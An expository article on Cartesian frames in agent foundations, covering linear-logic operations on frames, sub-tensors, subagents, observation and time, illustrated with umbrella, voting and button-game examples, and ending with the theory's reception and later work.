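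Assuming solves the meteor problem, in which a single column took away all of the agent's control. If S is the set of worlds without the meteor, 1_S ⊗ C deletes that column, and the agent again controls whether it has an umbrella. But we cannot assume something the agent can prevent. If S is the set of worlds where the agent has an umbrella, every column contains a world outside S, so no columns remain. This follows from the overlap theorem, since the agent of 1_S ensures S and the agent of C can prevent it.

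To illustrate committing, Garrabrant and colleagues return to the driver with three roads. They interpret the table without the country road as the result of the driver deciding not to take it. With S = {1, 5, 7}, the frame 1_S ⊸ D is exactly that table, because the country road leads only to 6. The same construction can model one agent before and after it makes a commitment.

### Linear logic

All these symbols come from linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. It treats an assumption as a resource that a proof must use exactly once and cannot, in general, copy or discard. A restaurant menu is the usual illustration. The last column below takes the restaurant as the agent.

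| | Name in linear logic | Meaning for frames | On a menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C ⊗ D** | multiplicative conjunction | one agent acts for both | a starter and a main course |
| **C ⅋ D** | multiplicative disjunction | tensor of the environments | no simple reading |
| **C ⊕ D** | additive disjunction | the agent picks the frame | fruit of the restaurant's choice |
| **C & D** | additive conjunction | the environment picks the frame | soup or salad, as the diner prefers |
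| **C ⊸ D** | linear implication | D with a C-shaped hole | a meal in return for payment |
| **C*** | negation | agent and environment swap | restaurant and diner swap |

With the multiplicative operations, the frames over W form a star-autonomous category. This is a category with a commutative and associative tensor that has an identity, a lollipop related to the tensor as above, and an object ⊥ such that applying "⊸ ⊥" twice to any object gives the object back. Here that object is the frame ⊥. *Affine logic for constructive mathematics* (2018) notes that the Chu construction always produces a star-autonomous category, and according to nLab's *star-autonomous category*, the logic of these categories is the multiplicative part of linear logic. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt, in *The notion of Chu space*, calls linear logic "the natural logic of Chu spaces". He adds that Barr's categories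 of 1979 already contained the essence of linear logic's multiplicative part, and that much of Girard's contribution was the proof theory.

Slogans from the logic can mislead when applied to agents. For example, the result that C ⊗ C ≃ ⊤ for any agent with some control is not the rule against copying, though the two look alike. Every frame has exactly one morphism to ⊤, because ⊤ has one row to map to and no columns to map back. So for these agents there is a morphism from C to C ⊗ C, and it respects copying because C ⊗ C has no columns where it could fail to.

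Copying fails in a different kind of case. Consider this frame:

| | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | x | y |
| **a₂** | y | z |

C's agent controls nothing, because both rows contain y. The tensor of C with itself has one column, in which (a₁, a₁) leads to x, (a₂, a₂) leads to z and the two mixed pairs lead to y. A morphism that copied the agent's choice would send each row of C to a pair of equal options, and therefore to x or z. The morphism equation would then require a column of C without y, but every column contains y. A morphism from C to C ⊗ C does exist, but it uses the agent's choice in one copy and a fixed option in the other.

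The team Jack ⊗ Kate illustrates the rule against throwing things away. A morphism from the team to Jack would discard Kate. Since morphisms carry control over, Jack would then control whether a majority votes for the party, as the team does. He doesn't have that control, so no such morphism exists.

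## Sub-tensors: real teams, their members and what an agent observes

The tensor includes every joint environment that two tables allow, even those that don't belong to the situation we want to model. Garrabrant's example is a game in which Alice and Bob each have a button, and pressing either one destroys the Earth. Let 0 be the world in which the Earth is gone and 1 the world in which it survives. Each player has the same frame:

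| | other presses | other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **press** | 0 | 0 |
| **refrain** | 0 | 1 |

Nobody else is playing, so the team's environment has nothing to decide and the team's true table has a single column. The tensor has two:

| | true column | extra column |
|---|---|---|
| **both press** | 0 | 0 |
| **only Alice presses** | 0 | 0 |
| **only Bob presses** | 0 | 0 |
| **neither presses** | 1 | 0 |

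These are the handshake frame and its tensor with itself, under new labels. In the extra column the Earth is lost even if both players refrain. Alice's and Bob's tables both allow this because each contains a column in which somebody else presses. The extra column would be correct if a third person had a button, but with only two players it is a spurious environment. Rohin Shah, who describes a similar game, calls the third person Charlie and points out that Alice's and Bob's frames alone cannot rule him out.

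With only the true column, Alice and Bob can ensure that the Earth survives if they both refrain, but adding the extra column takes away that ability.

Sums have spurious environments too. Take a prisoner's dilemma where the worlds are Alice's payoffs: she gets 2 if she and Bob both cooperate, 0 if only she does, 3 if only Bob does, and 1 if neither does. The sum of an Alice committed to cooperating and an Alice committed to defecting has four columns, two more than the table for the ordinary Alice, who can choose either move. In one of the extra columns Bob copies her move, and in the other he does the opposite, which he could do only if he saw it.

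### The vote with less detail

The tensor gave exactly the right team for the three voters when the worlds recorded every vote. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* then repeats the example with only two worlds, Y if the party happens and N if it doesn't, where the majority decides. Without duplicate columns, Jack's frame is:

| | no party either way | Jack's vote decides | party either way |
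|---|---|---|---|
| **Jack for** | N | Y | Y |
| **Jack against** | N | N | Y |

Kate's frame is the same. The true team of Jack and Kate has two columns, one for each way Luke can vote. To find the tensor, we fill in a two-by-two crossword whose words are all columns of this table. The only missing word is the one in which voting for the party stops it and voting against makes it happen. The tensor therefore has a column for every rule on two votes in which switching a vote to "for" never cancels the party. There are six of these monotone rules, listed here one per line:

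| Rule | both for | only Jack | only Kate | neither | When it applies in the coin version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **never** | N | N | N | N | Luke is dictator and votes against |
| **both needed** | Y | N | N | N | majority rules, Luke votes against |
| **Jack decides** | Y | Y | N | N | Jack is dictator |
| **Kate decides** | Y | N | Y | N | Kate is dictator |
| **one is enough** | Y | Y | Y | N | majority rules, Luke votes for |
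| **always** | Y | Y | Y | Y | Luke is dictator and votes for |

Under simple majority rule, only "both needed" and "one is enough" are real environments. The last column describes a different voting system, in which a coin toss determines whether the majority rules or one of the three becomes dictator. In that system all six environments are real. Once we delete duplicates, Jack's frame is the same under both systems, and so is Kate's, so two frames do not determine their team. Under majority rule, Jack and Kate together control whether the party happens, but the team in the tensor can neither ensure nor prevent it.

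The example also shows that the order of operations changes the result. If we take the tensor of the detailed frames and then forget who voted for what, we get two columns, but if we forget the votes first and then take the tensor, we get six. Sums and products give the same result in either order.

The discrepancy can only consist of extra columns. In each column of the tensor, the two members' tables agree on every world. Equal worlds stay equal when we merge worlds, so every column survives, but different worlds can become equal, which can admit new columns. More detailed worlds can therefore remove spurious environments. Shah notes that in the button game, we recover the true team if the worlds record who pressed.

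### Keeping some of the columns

When more detail isn't available, we can delete the spurious columns by hand. We must not delete too many, however, because Alice and Bob should still face the environments in their own tables. A *sub-tensor* of C and D is a frame (A × B, X, ⋄), where X is a subset of the tensor's columns and ⋄ gives the same worlds as in the tensor, such that

C ≃ (A, B × X, ⋄₁) and D ≃ (B, A × X, ⋄₂).

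Here a ⋄₁ (b, x) and b ⋄₂ (a, x) are both the world (a, b) ⋄ x. The first condition is that moving Bob's choice back into the environment recovers Alice's frame, apart from duplicates. The second is that moving Alice's choice back into the environment recovers Bob's frame, again apart from duplicates.

The tensor of the button game has two columns, so we have four subsets of columns to check. If we keep only the true column, Alice's recovered table is her original frame, with one column for Bob pressing and one for Bob refraining. If we keep both columns, her recovered table has four columns, but three of them are identical, so the table is still equivalent to her frame. The extra column alone fails because world 1 never appears, and the empty set fails because no worlds appear. The button game therefore has exactly two sub-tensors, the true team and the full tensor.

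The coarse vote has many more sub-tensors. Jack's recovered table must contain all three columns of his frame, and Kate's must contain all three of hers. Of the 64 subsets of the six rules, 40 meet this condition. One is the true majority team. Another contains only "Jack decides" and "Kate decides", so either Jack or Kate is dictator and Luke has no say. The recoverability condition excludes tables that contradict the members' frames, but choosing among the rest requires knowing how the vote works.

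The full tensor itself can fail the test. The tensor of the umbrella agent's frame with itself has no columns, so we cannot recover the frame's four worlds from it. A tensor with columns can also fail. The tensor that represents assuming rain lacks the sunny column of the umbrella agent's frame, and deleting more columns cannot restore it. So for finite tables, if the tensor is not one of its own sub-tensors, there are no sub-tensors.

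### Members of a team

Sub-tensors let us define what it means for an agent to be part of a larger one. C is a *multiplicative subagent* of D if D is equivalent to a sub-tensor of C and some frame C′. For example, if C is a football player and D is the team, C′ is the rest of the team.

Garrabrant and colleagues use an equivalent definition that doesn't mention the tensor. It asks for three sets P, Q and R and a function f that assigns a world to each triple (p, q, r), such that

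C ≃ (P, Q × R) and D ≃ (P × Q, R),

where f supplies the worlds in both tables. In the vote, P contains Jack's options, Q contains Kate's and R contains Luke's. The team of Jack and Kate chooses p and q and faces r. To get Jack's own frame, we move Kate's choice q into the environment.

We can turn a sub-tensor into an instance of the other definition by taking P and Q to be the two members' options and R to be the columns we kept. Recoverability then gives the first equivalence. In the other direction, each r in R fills in a complete crossword, with the world f(p, q, r) in row p and column q, so it is a column of the tensor. We form the sub-tensor from exactly the columns that arise this way.

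An agent can also be a smaller version of another because it has fewer options. C is an *additive subagent* of D if, up to equivalence, we can get C by deleting rows of D. The driver who has decided against the country road is an additive subagent of the driver with all three roads.

The general notion of a subagent covers both cases. C is a subagent of D if for every column e of C there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a column f of D such that h(f) = e. In other words, whatever environment C's agent faces, we can describe that agent as acting through D's agent in one of D's environments. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that C is a subagent of D exactly when C is a multiplicative subagent of some frame T that is an additive subagent of D.

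The construction of T starts with a table that has a row for each option a of C's agent and a column for each morphism (g, h) from C to D. The entry in row a and column (g, h) is g(a), an option of D's agent. The table shows how C's choice, together with everything else inside D, determines what D's agent does. The additive step deletes from D every option that never appears in the table, which leaves T. The multiplicative step follows because C's agent and the rest of the team can together produce any option in the table, and so any option of T.

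Garrabrant illustrates the theorem with a group of children deciding whether to play baseball or football. Choosing football makes the group a football team, with fewer options. Alice the football player is one member of that team, so these two steps make her a subagent of the original group.

The definition has a surprising consequence, which is that two different agents can be subagents of each other. Suppose Alice can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide:

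| | Bob picks cake | Bob picks pie |
|---|---|---|
| **cake** | cake | cake |
| **pie** | pie | pie |
| **let Bob decide** | cake | pie |

Alice is a member of the team of Alice and Bob, which chooses between cake and pie. If Alice commits to deciding for herself, the last row of her frame disappears and the two columns become duplicates, so her frame becomes equivalent to the team's. The team is therefore an additive subagent of Alice, which shows that a subagent in this sense is not always a smaller agent.

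### Observation as a kind of teamwork

For Garrabrant, an agent observes a fact if it can make its behaviour depend on that fact in any way it likes. An agent *observes* a set S of worlds if for any two options a₀ and a₁ it has an option a₂ that carries out "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁". For every column e, the world a₂·e must equal a₀·e if a₂·e is in S, and a₁·e if a₂·e is not in S.

The original umbrella agent doesn't observe rain, because it has no option for taking the umbrella only when it rains. The four-row agent does:

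| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **always take it** | ur | us |
| **only in rain** | ur | ns |
| **only in sun** | nr | us |
| **never take it** | nr | ns |

Combining any two of these rows into a policy that depends on the weather gives a row already in the table. For example, "only in sun if it rains, otherwise only in rain" is the same as "never take it".

Shah explains why an agent cannot observe a fact that it can influence. Suppose that in some environment, option a makes S true and option b makes it false. The policy "b if S, otherwise a" would then make S false if it were true and true if it were false, so no option can carry it out. The converse does not hold, since the original umbrella agent cannot influence the rain but still doesn't observe it.

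The tensor gives an equivalent definition. An agent is *powerless outside* S if every column of its table either lies wholly inside S or contains the same world in every row. Its choice then makes no difference unless the world is in S. Now divide the possible worlds into finitely many cases S₁, ..., Sₙ. The agent of C observes which case holds exactly when

C ≃ C₁ ⊗ ... ⊗ Cₙ,

where the agent of each Cᵢ is powerless outside Sᵢ. An observing agent is thus equivalent to a team with one member for each thing it might observe.

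For the umbrella, one member acts only in rain and the other only in sun:

| Rain member | rain | sun, umbrella | sun, no umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| **take it** | ur | us | ns |
| **leave it** | nr | us | ns |

| Sun member | sun | rain, umbrella | rain, no umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| **take it** | us | ur | nr |
| **leave it** | ns | ur | nr |

Their team has four rows. We can find its columns by starting from the world that results if both members take the umbrella. This world must be ur or us, because the sun member's choice rules out ns and the rain member's rules out nr. If it is ur, the sun member is in its "rain, umbrella" column, so changing its choice has no effect. Changing the rain member's choice turns ur into nr, where the sun member again has no effect. This determines the whole rainy column. Starting from us, the same reasoning with the roles swapped determines the sunny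 column. The tensor therefore has two columns, and its table is the same as the one for the four-row agent above.

The product of the rain-only and sun-only frames gives the same table, but sunny worlds do not exist for its rain part. In the tensor, they exist for the rain member, which cannot affect them. Garrabrant calls the product view *updateful*, because the agent discards the possibilities it has ruled out, and the tensor view *updateless*. He prefers the updateless view because it extends better to imperfect observation. A member can have a small effect outside its own case, but it is harder to say what it would mean for sunny worlds to exist only slightly.

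One reader of the series reported an exception for agents with no options. It involves the frame with no rows and no columns, whose agent observes everything because there are no pairs of options to combine. Garrabrant's recipe for the team members gives more copies of this empty frame. The tensor of two copies has no rows but one column, so it is not equivalent to the original, and the recipe fails. The definition above still works because it lets us choose the members. We can take one copy of the empty frame and let all the other members be 1, the identity for the tensor, whose agent is powerless outside any set.

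### Time

The definition of observation given so far is too strict for an agent that acts more than once. In one of Garrabrant's examples, Yosef chooses the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe chooses the second and Yosef chooses the third. Yosef sees Zoe's digit before making his last choice, but it isn't observable in his frame as a whole, because his first digit cannot depend on it.

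The solution is to move Yosef's first choice into the environment, which Garrabrant calls *externalizing* it. The new environment supplies one of four combinations of the first two digits, and Yosef has sixteen options, one for each function from those digits to the third. This new agent does observe Zoe's digit. It is also a multiplicative subagent of the original Yosef, whose other part picks the first digit.

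Repeating this step after each move gives a sequence of frames that represents time, each a multiplicative subagent of the one before. Along the sequence, the agent keeps its earlier observations and can gain new ones, but its control can only stay the same or shrink.

### Reception and later work

Shah's review was favourable. He wrote that AI safety researchers had long discussed where to draw the line around an agent but had lacked a good formalization. He especially liked the account of observation, and could reconstruct arguments for many of the theorems without reading the proofs. But he found the general definition of a subagent so unintuitive that he left it out of his summary.

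The tensor has had less influence than the ideas built on it. The main text of the 2021 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues develops multiplicative subagents using only the three-set definition and a variant of it. The conclusion mentions operations on frames that correspond to those of linear logic, but leaves their usefulness to future work.

*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) builds on Cartesian frames but avoids combining them. It treats a language model as a simulator that can represent many agents at once, and gives each agent its own dimension of a larger table. Marks describes this as an alternative notation that is simpler for the purpose. The notation also avoids spurious environments, because the modeller specifies the joint outcome from the start, as the function f does in the three-set definition.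 However, the modeller must already know how the agents' choices combine to produce that outcome.

Garrabrant moved on to finite factored sets. A factored set describes each possible world by its answers to a fixed list of questions, as coordinates describe a point, and every combination of answers picks out exactly one world. In Daniel Filan's interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Garrabrant hoped to carry much of the theory of frames over to this setting. He proposed that a member is a subagent of a team if, once we know what the team does, learning the member's choice tells us nothing more about the world. Unlike the original definition, this one treats the member and the world symmetrically, and he suspected that it might lose something.

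In a 2022 comment on his post *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant wrote that he cared more about developing factored sets than Cartesian frames. But in the post itself, he expressed doubt about factored sets. He had hoped to find one true underlying way to factor the world, and now thought we might need several frames with no common factorization beneath them.

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to use the tensor, par or sub-tensors to model agents, although interest in the underlying problem continues. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* cites a result that an agent's optimal policy can depend on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn, and calls a precise mathematical construction of reference frames a natural next step.
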